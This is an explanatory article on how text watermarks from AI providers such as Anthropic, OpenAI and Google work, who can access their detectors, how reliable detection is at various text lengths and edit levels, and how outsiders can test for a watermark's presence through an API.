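# What third parties can verify about AI-generated text through an API alone

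## What a third party can see through an API and what it may want to prove

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and the company that runs the model, its provider, controls each step. Most customers have no copy of the model and use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt and receive a reply. The provider therefore holds the strongest evidence of a text's origin: the logs of requests and replies, the model's internal probabilities and, if the provider marks its output, the secret needed to read the mark. A verifier, meaning anyone else who wants to establish where a text came from, usually has the text and perhaps an account they can use to generate more text like it.

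The gap began to matter in practice in 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI started watermarking their models' text under the EU AI Act. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see. A secret number, called the key, determines the pattern and is needed to detect it.

### The parties

Suppose a newspaper, the recipient, gets a feature article from a content agency. The agency wrote it with a language model and told the paper which one. The agency is the API customer, which pays for calls to a hosted model and resells the output. It sends its prompts to a relay, an intermediary that offers many companies' models at one address. The relay may pass each request to the model's provider or to a cloud partner, a hosting firm such as Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud that offers the provider's model on its own platform.

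Each of these parties can affect the text the newspaper receives. The relay can send the request to a cheaper model and bill for the expensive one. The agency can rewrite the reply by hand, run it through a second model, or paste two paragraphs of it into an article that a person wrote. The agency may know little more than the newspaper does, because it sees only the relay's replies, not how they were produced.

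### How a model picks its next token

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Software outside the model draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

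The software engineer Tim Bray illustrates the random draw of the next word with a sentence that begins "my favorite tropical fruit is". The model might give mango a weight of 30, lychee 20 and papaya 10. The computer then picks a random number from 1 to 60 and chooses mango if the number is 30 or lower, lychee if it is 31 to 50, and papaya if it is higher. Computers usually generate such numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Watermarking relies on the fact that anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the draws.

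The draw matters more when the model has more choice, which entropy measures. For a distribution with probabilities *p*, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all tokens, in bits. A fair choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and the fruit example has about 1.46 bits. Suppose the model is completing "the capital of Germany is" and puts 99.9% on "Berlin" and the rest on one other token. The entropy is then about 0.01 bits, and the random number almost never changes the output.

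Real text mixes the two situations. In a 55-word sample paragraph in Every's magazine explainer, *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, eight words had a ready alternative. Entropy may be lower than expected even when a model is invited to choose freely. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to end a sentence with one of four words. The entropy of its choices ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even choice among four. According to Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, larger and more advanced models tend to have less entropy in their next-token choices, and training on human feedback can reduce it further. Customers also change the entropy through sampling settings. A low temperature, for instance, concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

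### The green list

The easiest watermark to follow is the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. In the version with a secret key, the generating software does four things before each token:

1. It combines the key with the preceding token (or the last few) and computes a seed from them.
2. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
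4. It draws the next token from the resulting distribution as usual.

The split changes whenever the preceding token changes, so no word is green everywhere and a reader has no favourite vocabulary to notice.

With δ = 2, the weight of each green token grows by a factor of *e*², about 7.4. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens and only one is green, it picks the green one 88% of the time. The added weight has almost no effect when the model strongly favors one token. Suppose the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack". If "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, "Obama" still comes out 99.3% of the time. An earlier, cruder version banned red tokens outright, which made the watermark very easy to detect but would sometimes have made "Barack Obama" impossible to write.

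### The key holder's test

The key holder can later take any text, recompute the split at every position and count the green tokens. This requires neither the model nor the prompt. A person who wrote without knowledge of the key should land on green about half the time, so a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. Chance spreads the count around that figure with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If the count is 130, the excess is 30 tokens, and

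z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2.

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance predicts. It converts into a p-value, the probability that a text without the watermark would score at least this high. For 130 green tokens out of 200, the p-value is about one in 90,000. Because the calculation assumes that the text is unmarked, the p-value is not the probability that a human wrote it, though it can easily be misread that way.

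The key holder picks a threshold, which determines the false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts flagged) and the detection rate (the share of marked texts flagged). Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches at about 128 green tokens, for a false positive rate of 0.003%. They generated about 500 passages of news-like text with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, at δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of them. At the weaker setting of δ = 1, it detected 76.7%, and raising the threshold to z = 5 cut that to 50.4%.

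Most of the watermarked passages that the detector missed were low-entropy. In one, the model had memorised a newspaper interview and reproduced it nearly word for word, and the watermarked version scored z = −1.13, slightly below chance. Repetition causes false positives instead. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one random assignment, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated pair only once.

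The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common the mark is. According to OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%. Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 submissions through a detector with those rates, and 50 of them carry the mark. The detector flags 40 of the 50 and nine or ten of the other 950, so about one flag in five is wrong. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, describes a false positive in legal or regulatory use as a possible wrongful accusation. An editor who confronts a freelancer over a flagged submission runs the same risk.

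### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green list shifts the model's probabilities, which slightly but measurably reduces the quality of the text. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, avoids this in its standard configuration. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

The software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens. It uses the seed to derive several functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a random bit, 0 or 1. It then draws candidates from the model's next-token distribution (the same token may turn up more than once) and pairs them off. In the first round, the candidate with the higher bit under the first function advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The second round uses the second function, and so on until one token is left, so three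 rounds need eight candidates.

Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, plays this through for a sentence about cold weather with four possible next words. In his draw "gray" beats "overcast" in the final. The outcome of a single draw is partly luck, but the odds can be calculated. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule for one round: a token with probability *p* and bit *g* leaves the round with probability *p*(1 + *g* − *r*), where *r* is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Applied to Raschka's words and bits, the rule gives:

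| Word | Model's probability | Bits in rounds 1, 2, 3 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 50% | 1, 0, 1 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 82.4% |
| overcast | 30% | 0, 1, 0 | 13.5% | 25.2% | 7.9% |
| gloomy | 15% | 0, 0, 1 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| cloudy | 5% | 1, 0, 0 | 7.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Here the key has raised the probability of "gray" from 50% to 82%. If the four preceding tokens were different, the bits would be different too, and the key might favor "overcast" instead. Averaged over all seeds, these changes cancel out and each word keeps the probability the model gave it, which is what Dathathri and colleagues mean by "non-distortionary". The software also switches the watermark off when the same four tokens recur within a reply, so that one context doesn't repeatedly favor the same words.

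To test a text, the key holder recomputes the bits for every token in it and takes their mean. Unmarked text should average 0.5. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which gives 6,000 bits for a 200-token text. If the bits are independent, their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so a mean of 0.527 is about as unlikely by chance as 130 green tokens out of 200.

Entropy also limits this scheme. Under the rule above, when two words are equally likely, the winner of the first round has an average bit of 0.625. When one word is certain, the average stays at 0.5 because every candidate is the same word. Later rounds add less because each round leaves less choice for the next.

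Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public SynthID-Text code on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 39% of 200-token prose passages on both models, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On code, detection was barely better than chance. These rates are far below the green list's 98.4%, despite a much more lenient threshold. The difference is probably due partly to the models, since chat-tuned models tend to leave less entropy than a plain text predictor like OPT, and partly to the green list's distortion of the text.

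### What is missing without the key

The newspaper cannot do any of this arithmetic, because it can read the 200 tokens but cannot tell which are green. If it guesses a key, it will count about 100 green tokens whether or not the text is marked. Another provider's key works no better than a guess, so Google's detector cannot detect Anthropic's mark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to work out the lists by feeding token sequences to a public detector and recording the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and lists that depend on one preceding token, a complete tabulation takes 2.5 billion tokens, and a partial one is conceivable. With four preceding tokens, the window SynthID-Text uses, the same formula gives about 3 × 10²³ tokens.

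A provider can choose whether to keep the watermark key secret. If it published the key, anyone could run the test, but anyone could also see which words to change to remove the mark. Nemecek and colleagues point to schemes with a public key that lets anyone check a mark but not forge one. With the watermarks now in use on Claude and ChatGPT, the provider decides who may check.

### Levels of access

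A verifier's options depend on what it can get hold of. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the verifier can do | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Examine its style and wording | The newspaper |
| Sampling through an API | Send chosen prompts many times and compare the replies | Anyone with an account |
| Sampling with token probabilities | Read the probabilities of the likeliest tokens directly | Customers of APIs that return them |
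| The provider's detector | Submit a text and receive a verdict | Organisations the provider admits |
| The key | Compute the score and choose the threshold | The provider |
| The model itself | Recompute every next-token distribution; generate with and without the mark | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |

Sampling alone, which researchers call black-box access, is useful because the verifier controls the prompts, but it can require many replies. If a model picks "gray" half the time, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 replies. An API that returns token probabilities can supply the figure in one call. Desyatirikov, working only with prompts and replies, needed nearly 5,000 usable replies from Claude Fable for one round of a single test.

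No level of access includes another. A fact-checker with access to a detector may never have called the model, and an API customer who has made thousands of calls may have no access to the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists media among the organisations eligible for its detector, which is in private preview, so the newspaper could apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes access that starts with researchers. Access to a detector still provides much less information than a key. Nemecek and colleagues note that existing detectors compute a score internally but their public interfaces return only a verdict, so the user can't see how close the score was to the threshold or what verdict another threshold would have given.

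The SynthID-Text code is public, so anyone can choose a key, watermark an open model and have everything in the bottom two rows of the table. Such experiments provide evidence about the method, but they cannot show how strongly Anthropic applies it or whether Anthropic turns it off for low-entropy text. Nemecek and colleagues attribute much of the 2026 dispute over watermarking to people mistaking evidence about the method for evidence about the product.

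### What the newspaper could ask

The newspaper wants to know where the article came from, which involves several questions that need different evidence. Answering one may leave the others open. For example, if the article carries Claude's watermark, the agency may have used Claude to write it or to translate a human reporter's piece.

- Does the article carry the watermark of the provider the agency named?
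- Does that provider's model watermark its text at all? A test that tries to answer this without the key is a presence test.
- Are the provider's assurances true, for instance that the mark leaves quality alone, adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user?
- Could the agency or the newspaper put a mark of its own on text from an API? It would have to be a post-hoc watermark, which works on finished text, by rewriting it or by choosing among several complete candidates. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) proposes one for people who can only sample.
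- If nobody can read a watermark in the article, did an AI write it?
- Which model wrote it? Researchers call this attribution.
- Does the relay serve the model it names, or has it substituted another for some or all requests?
- Did this text come from the particular call that the agency shows in its records? One possible form of proof is attestation, a signed statement by secure hardware about which program it is running.
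- What does the law oblige the provider and the agency to make checkable?

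## Checking a text with the provider's own watermark detector

If the content agency says it used Claude, the newspaper's most direct check is to run the article through Anthropic's detector. First it should find out whether Claude was watermarking its text when the agency generated the article, whether Anthropic will give the newspaper access, and whether the article is long enough to test. If Claude wasn't watermarking its text, or the article is very short, a negative result is almost no evidence against the agency's claim.

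### Whether the model was marking its text at the time

The provider adds a watermark while the model generates text, so text generated before the provider turned watermarking on has none. The verifier therefore needs to know which model supposedly wrote the text, when, and through which service. The agency's invoices or API logs should show this.

Claude has the widest coverage. Anthropic marks text from all supported models by default, in its own apps, in its API and on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. In August 2026, Anthropic said it does this worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Text obtained through a relay is also marked, provided the relay actually passes the request to Claude. Models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 have had the watermark since launch. Anthropic has been adding it to earlier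 models since then, and by early December its list of supported models went back to Claude Opus 3. The list has no start dates, so if the agency says Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the article in September, the newspaper cannot tell from the list whether Haiku's text was already being marked.

Six older models are also an exception: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3. Their output may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top_k and top_p. Top_k limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With these models, the newspaper should ask the agency for its sampling settings as well as the date.

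OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, covers much less. On October 5, 2026, according to Rijo, OpenAI said it would phase in the watermark over the coming weeks for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Elsewhere, ChatGPT text stays unmarked by default. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI did not say which models these are or what makes a user's text eligible. It was also working with cloud partners on marking the text they serve. An article that a New York agency wrote with ChatGPT in November therefore probably has no watermark. An article written through the API has one only if somebody chose to add it, and an agency that wants to hide its use of AI has no reason to do so.

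For Gemini, Google's family of models, the evidence is patchier. Google DeepMind (2024) documented text watermarking for the Gemini app and web experience, and Google signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content in July 2026 (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). The best source on the API is a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer of a small EU-based game asked in order to comply with the AI Act. The first person to answer said that API text carried no watermark and that Google had no plans for one. After checking with "the team", the same person posted a correction saying that API text does carry the SynthID watermark, and so does text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's developer tools.

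Other developers asked for confirmation model by model. They were told only that Google applies SynthID across several kinds of content and does not publish activation dates for individual models, and that forum replies are informational. Gemini API text is therefore probably watermarked, but a verifier cannot establish when watermarking began. The model named in a request may also differ from the one that produced the text, because Google said it would redirect requests for gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite from December 1, 2026.

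| Source of the text | Watermark | Who can check the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, from Anthropic or a cloud partner | On by default worldwide; unreliable for six older models at changed sampling settings | Eligible organisations and some enterprises, on application |
| ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | Phased in from October 2026 for eligible users | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| ChatGPT and Codex elsewhere | Off by default | As above |
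| OpenAI API | Off unless the customer turns it on; selected models only | As above |
| Gemini app | On | No public tool for text |
| Gemini API | On, according to a corrected forum reply; no start dates | No public tool for text |

### Who can use the detectors

Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test a text for Claude's mark. Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. A freelancer accused of using Claude is not among them. Organisations apply through a request form, and the detector shows whether a text carries a supported Claude mark. Anthropic also admits selected enterprises that need to check their own Claude output to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The content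 agency might qualify on that ground and offer to run the test itself, but the newspaper would then have to trust the agency to report the result accurately.

OpenAI decides case by case on applications to use its detector. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and does not identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations. According to Rijo, OpenAI kept the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

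Google offers no watermark detector for text from its hosted models. Its SynthID Detector portal accepts only images, video and audio. The open-source SynthID-Text detector works only for people who run a model themselves and hold the watermarking key. Google Cloud has a detection service for images in private preview. Text support is in development, with no release date.

Anthropic's free Content Checker and OpenAI's public verification page cannot find a watermark in an article pasted into an email. The Content Checker reads Content Credentials, which are signed notes about origin that Claude attaches to the files it makes. OpenAI's page covers images and audio.

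Asking the chatbot whether it wrote the text is no substitute for the detector. The model has no access to the key, so it can only judge the style, and models do not seem especially good at recognising their own writing. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each wrote 1,000 texts. Each model then judged whether each of these texts, and 1,000 human-written ones, came from a human or a machine. Models had no consistent advantage on their own texts. Some did slightly better on them than on texts from other models of the same generation, and others did slightly worse. The only possible answers were "human" and "machine", so a correct answer would not have identified the model.

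### How much text the detector needs

In OpenAI's own tests on psychology content, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words), at a target false positive rate of 1%. Psychology is a favorable subject for detection because the model can phrase a point in many ways. Rijo reports that OpenAI called its detection rates for mathematics "substantially lower".

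A rough calculation extends these figures to shorter texts. A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above the average score for unmarked text. For the detector to catch 80% of marked 200-token passages, their average score must be about 3.2 standard deviations above the unmarked average. The watermark's signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens and chance variation grows with the square root, so halving the length divides the 3.2 by √2. That gives about 2.2 at 100 tokens, for a detection rate of about 47%. At 50 tokens, the rate is about 23%. The same method predicts 98% at 400 tokens, where OpenAI measured 95%, so it is a little optimistic there. It also ignores that passages probably differ in how much choice they leave the model.

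Anthropic's two explanatory pages on the watermark give no detection rates or minimum length. Anthropic says that detection works poorly on small samples and that the mark is sparser in factual passages and in code, though code comments leave some room for it. Nemecek and colleagues measured a detection rate of 39% for SynthID-Text on 200-token prose from open models. That is a reason not to assume that Claude's detector matches OpenAI's 80%, although the study's models and settings were not Anthropic's.

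Editing weakens the mark too. Rijo puts detection of OpenAI's watermark at 17% after 25% of the words change. The drop could be larger or smaller for a text of a different length or subject, but a steep drop would be expected given how most of these watermarks work. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so altering one token also disrupts the scores of the next four. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random places, the chance that a given token and its four predecessors all survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The newspaper should therefore submit the article before editing it, and ask the agency for the earliest draft.

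Detection is also harder when only part of a text is marked. Suppose the agency pasted 400 tokens of marked ChatGPT text into a 2,000-token article that a person wrote. Tested alone, the passage would have a 95% chance of detection. If the detector gives the whole article a single score, the 1,600 unmarked tokens add chance variation but no signal, and by the same arithmetic the detection rate drops to about 29%. The newspaper could submit the article in five parts instead, but that raises the chance of at least one false positive in an entirely unmarked article from 1% to about 5%.

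### How far to trust a hit

A flagged text is more likely to be watermarked when a larger share of the submitted texts are. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each, and 100 of the texts are watermarked. At OpenAI's rates, the detector flags 80 of the 100 and 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of the flagged texts are watermarked. If only 10 of the 1,000 are watermarked, it flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so about 45% of the flagged texts are watermarked.

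In general, if π is the share of texts that carry the mark, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of hits that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When marked texts are rare, lowering the false positive rate *f* helps far more than raising the detection rate *d*. In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, the French AI company Mistral reports that its new watermark and detector find 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's figures and to a stricter detector like Mistral's, with a detection rate of 93%.

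| Detection rate and false positive rate | Hits that are right if 100 of 1,000 texts are marked | Hits that are right if 10 of 1,000 texts are marked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 1% (OpenAI, 200 tokens) | 90% | 45% |
| 95% and 1% (OpenAI, 400 tokens) | 91% | 49% |
| 17% and 1% (OpenAI, after a quarter of the words change) | 65% | 15% |
| 93% and 0.1% (similar to Mistral's) | 99% | 90% |

Doubling the length of the text barely improves the reliability of a positive result, but cutting the false positive rate to a tenth doubles that reliability when few texts are watermarked. The companies' rankings of each other's watermarks deserve less weight because each company chose its own test. In OpenAI's comparisons, its textGrain matched or beat the alternatives, including SynthID-Text. In Mistral's comparisons, Mistral's new watermark beat both.

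To estimate π, the newspaper has to consider the watermark's coverage. If an agency says it writes with Claude, most of its articles should carry the mark, and a hit is almost certainly right. Many American readers may have used ChatGPT to write their letters, but ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default in the United States. If one letter in 1,000 carries OpenAI's mark, a hit on a 200-token letter is right only about 7% of the time.

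Testing several texts from the same source helps. If a freelancer has filed ten unmarked articles, a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a nearly 10% chance of flagging at least one, but only about a 0.4% chance of flagging two or more. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A standard paragraph reused in every article could cause the same error each time, so it is best to cut such passages before testing.

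### What a genuine hit means

Even a correct detection does not show what the model contributed to a text. Claude's key can be used to estimate, in Anthropic's words, "the likelihood this was partly written by Claude," but not to distinguish an article Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that drafts a press release by hand and has Claude clean it up, translate it or format it. The release could then carry Claude's watermark.

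The strength of the mark depends on how many of the words the model chose. If a reporter writes an article in Portuguese and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word, and the translation carries the watermark although the reporting is all human. If Claude only corrects the grammar, nearly all the words are still the reporter's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. If Claude supplies the argument, structure and facts of an article and a person then completely rewrites it, little or no mark will remain. A newspaper that forbids AI-written articles but allows machine translation therefore can't enforce that rule with a detector alone. It would need the reporter's notes, the original-language draft or the record of the conversation with Claude.

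A hit may also come from only part of a text. Anthropic warns that people may excerpt marked content or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it. For example, a human-written feature about chatbots contains marked text if it quotes a long marked reply from Claude. The mark holds no information about the user, so it cannot show whether the agency, the freelancer or somebody they copied from made the request.

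### What a miss means

When the detector finds nothing, the article may still be AI-generated. The model the newspaper suspects may have written it before the provider added the watermark, or through a feature that does not support watermarking. The text may be too short, too factual or too heavily edited for the detector to find the mark. Another provider's model may also have written it, since Anthropic's detector can find only Anthropic's mark.

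A miss should lower the newspaper's suspicion only slightly if few API customers use the watermark. Suppose the newspaper thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's API produced a 200-token text. If every customer used the watermark, a miss would reduce that chance to about 17%, because the detector would have found the mark in four cases out of five. If only one customer in ten used it, nine out of ten API texts would have no mark to find, and a miss would reduce the chance only to about 48%.

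A miss is more informative for Claude, which marks its text by default. If the article is long and unedited, a miss is evidence that no supported Claude model wrote it, but the newspaper cannot say how strong that evidence is without a published detection rate for Claude. Either way, a miss does not prove that a person wrote the article.

### Whether the result would stand up in court

A newspaper can act on a probability alone, but a court will also want to know how often the method is wrong. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tests watermark detection against two American standards. The first is the *Daubert* test, which federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. They consider whether a method can be tested, has been peer reviewed, has a known error rate, has standards governing its use, and is generally accepted by experts. The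 second is a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that divides digital forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting.

The study covered three methods in an open-source toolkit called MarkLLM: the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues; Unigram, a variant whose green list never changes; and SynthID-Text. For each method, the researchers ran 15 prompts twice to generate 30 watermarked texts of 50 tokens each. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for the two green-list methods and Gemma-2-9B for SynthID-Text. They also reworded human-written texts and tested them to measure false positives.

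| Method | Unaltered marked texts missed | False positives on human-written controls | Forensic score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0 of 237 | 37 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 237 | 40 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) | 35 |

The SynthID-Text detector also returned "uncertain" for any score within 0.03 of the 0.5 threshold. All 24 of the texts it missed fell in that band, so none were labeled unmarked, but an expert witness would have had no finding to report. One of the false positives was a standard typing-test sentence, which scored 0.566.

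The miss rates are high largely because the texts were only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the shortest length in OpenAI's figures. The green-list detector used a threshold of z = 4. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens, or 80% of the total, to reach that threshold, while a 200-token text needs only 64%. The miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how detectors perform on a newspaper feature, but they do suggest that detectors often miss watermarks in short emails, reviews and messages, which also end up in court. The rates are also imprecise because each method was tested on only 30 texts. The 95% confidence interval for the green list's miss rate runs from 52% to 83%.

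The false positives are harder to dismiss. If a deployed detector had a false positive rate of 5.4% instead of 1%, a hit in the earlier example with 10 marked texts in 1,000 would be right about 13% of the time instead of 45%. But Tamim and Khan measured the 5.4% rate on the open-source version of SynthID-Text at one threshold. They say they cannot speak for Google's production system, and the figure doesn't apply to Claude's version either. Their finding that moving the threshold by 10% reverses 93.6% of SynthID-Text verdicts is less striking than it sounds, because a shift of that size covers most of the range of scores. Ten percent of 0.5 is 0.05, and the scores ranged only from about 0.49 to 0.56.

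The forensic score in the table comes from 12 criteria worth up to five points each, such as repeatability, known error rate and independence. A method must also meet three other requirements, including documented error rates. Unigram scored 40, the minimum for "conditionally forensic ready", although it missed more watermarked texts than either of the other methods. Tamim and Khan take this to show the limits of scoring systems, and it is a good reason to give the error counts more weight than the total scores.

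According to the study, all three methods meet the *Daubert* criteria of testability and peer review, but none has a stable error rate or accepted forensic standards, and researchers accept them but forensic practitioners do not yet. Longer texts and better detectors would not make the error rate stable, because it changes with each text's length, subject and editing. People can also deliberately remove or forge watermarks, and hardly any of the watermarks the study's detectors had found survived alterations that kept the meaning.

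A lawyer relying on a verdict from a provider's detector would have to ask the provider for the false positive rate on texts of similar length and subject, and for the threshold used on the day of the test. Whoever runs the test can prepare for this by keeping the exact text submitted, the date, the detector's full reply and a hash of the file (a short code that changes if any character does).

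## Testing from outside whether a model's text is watermarked

A presence test checks, without the key, whether a model watermarks its text at all, whereas a provider's detector checks a single text. Anyone with an account can run a presence test. A content agency that uses the Gemini API might run one because Google doesn't publish when it began watermarking each model's text. A regulator might run one to check what a provider says about its watermarking. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2024) notes that such tests could also help people who want to forge or strip a watermark, since they usually need to know first that there is one.

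The tests repeat the same context many times. In the earlier sentence about cold weather, the key raised the probability of "gray" from 50% to 82%. Such shifts cancel out over many different contexts, but not if the same four tokens come before the choice every time. A tester who gets the model to write those four tokens 100 times will see "gray" about 82 times. That figure alone doesn't prove there is a watermark, since the tester doesn't know that the probability without it was 50%. The tester therefore changes the preceding tokens and looks for shifts in word choice that the tokens' meaning can't explain.

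### The Red-Green test

Gloaguen and colleagues' main test is for watermarks that, like the green list, favor different words after different tokens. It has six steps:

1. Write 90 prompts, each asking the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The prompts combine ten openings with different verbs (the prefixes) and nine repeated digits (the contexts).
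2. Try several lists until the model varies its choice, and note the fruit it picks most often.
3. Collect 100 usable replies to each prompt and record how often they contain that fruit. The results form a grid of 90 cells, with a row for each prefix and a column for each context.
4. Convert each share *p* to a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and subtract the median of its row. Flag a cell as red if it is more than 1.96 noise levels below zero, and green if it is that far above. The noise level is the typical spread of the logits within a row.
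5. In each column, count the red flags and the green flags and keep the larger number. The test statistic, *S*, is the highest of these nine numbers minus the lowest.
6. Shuffle the 90 cells at random 10,000 times and recompute *S* each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that reach the original *S*, rounded up for sampling error, so it can't go below about 0.0005.

Suppose a model usually picks plums half the time, but the watermark key makes plums less likely after 3333. Their share then falls to 20%, and the logit from 0 to −1.39, whether the sentence begins "I bought" or "I picked". If the noise level is 0.5, the threshold is 0.98, so all ten cells in that column are flagged red. If some other column has no flags, *S* is 10. In an unmarked model, about one cell in 20 crosses the threshold by chance, which leaves four or five flags scattered over the grid. Shuffling the cells changes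 that scattered pattern little, whereas it breaks up the watermarked model's full column.

Gloaguen and colleagues applied eight versions of the green-list watermark to each of seven open models. Their test's median p-value was below 0.05 in 54 of the 56 combinations, and both misses were on Qwen2-7B. The median was never below 0.05 on an unwatermarked model. A run of the test cost less than $3 at the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4o.

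The test also detected SynthID-Text on the open model Gemma-7B, but only when the run of digits was exactly as long as the watermark's window, the stretch of preceding tokens that sets the seed. On a model that reads each digit as one token, 33333 contains the four-token window 3333 twice. SynthID-Text doesn't apply the watermark when a window repeats, so the fruit that follows is unmarked. A tester can estimate the window's length by putting a different digit in front of the run and lengthening the run until that digit stops affecting the choice. For the simplest green list, this took about 5,000 more queries.

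The test found no evidence of a watermark on the APIs of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with p-values between 0.64 and 1.00. It also found none on the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which agreed with Google's account of where it was using SynthID-Text at the time. No provider had said that any of these APIs returned watermarked text, so the results can't show whether the test would have detected a watermark there.

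### Tests for other kinds of watermark

Some watermarks use a fixed list of secret numbers instead of computing a seed from the preceding tokens. Each reply starts at a random place in the list and works through it in order. The same prompt and starting place always produce the same reply, so a list of 256 numbers allows at most 256 different replies to one prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues sent the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and compared the first 50 tokens of each reply. An unmarked model should give about 1,000 different openings. The expected count is 251 with a list of 256 numbers and 791 with a list of 2,048. The test detected the watermark at both list lengths on all seven models.

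Other schemes store contexts across replies and turn the watermark off when a context recurs. The tester asks for a choice between two fruits after a random string, repeats the request so that the string is in memory, and then compares the answers with those given when the memory is empty. This takes only about 150 queries, but the tester has to guess when the provider clears the memory. For the commercial APIs, Gloaguen and colleagues assumed that this happens every 1,000 seconds.

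Liu, Guan and colleagues tried to cover all these families with one method, Water-Probe, in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024). The tester asks the model to write a fixed string, such as "abcd", and then name a country with a large population. Changing the string changes the seed, which may make the model answer India more often and China less often. The tester repeats the comparison with a second question that has similar answers. If changing the string shifts both sets of answers in the same direction, the model probably has a watermark. Where the provider uses a fixed list of numbers, the tester instead asks for a few random words at the start and groups the replies that begin alike, since these mostly come from the same place in the list.

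Water-Probe measures the agreement between the two shifts on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Across nine open models, the fixed-string version averaged 0.03 without a watermark and between 0.37 and 0.85 with a watermark that depends on preceding tokens. It did not detect watermarks that use a fixed list. The random-word version detected all the watermarks tested, but it needed at least 10,000 replies, compared with 1,000 for the fixed-string version. The main experiments did not include SynthID-Text.

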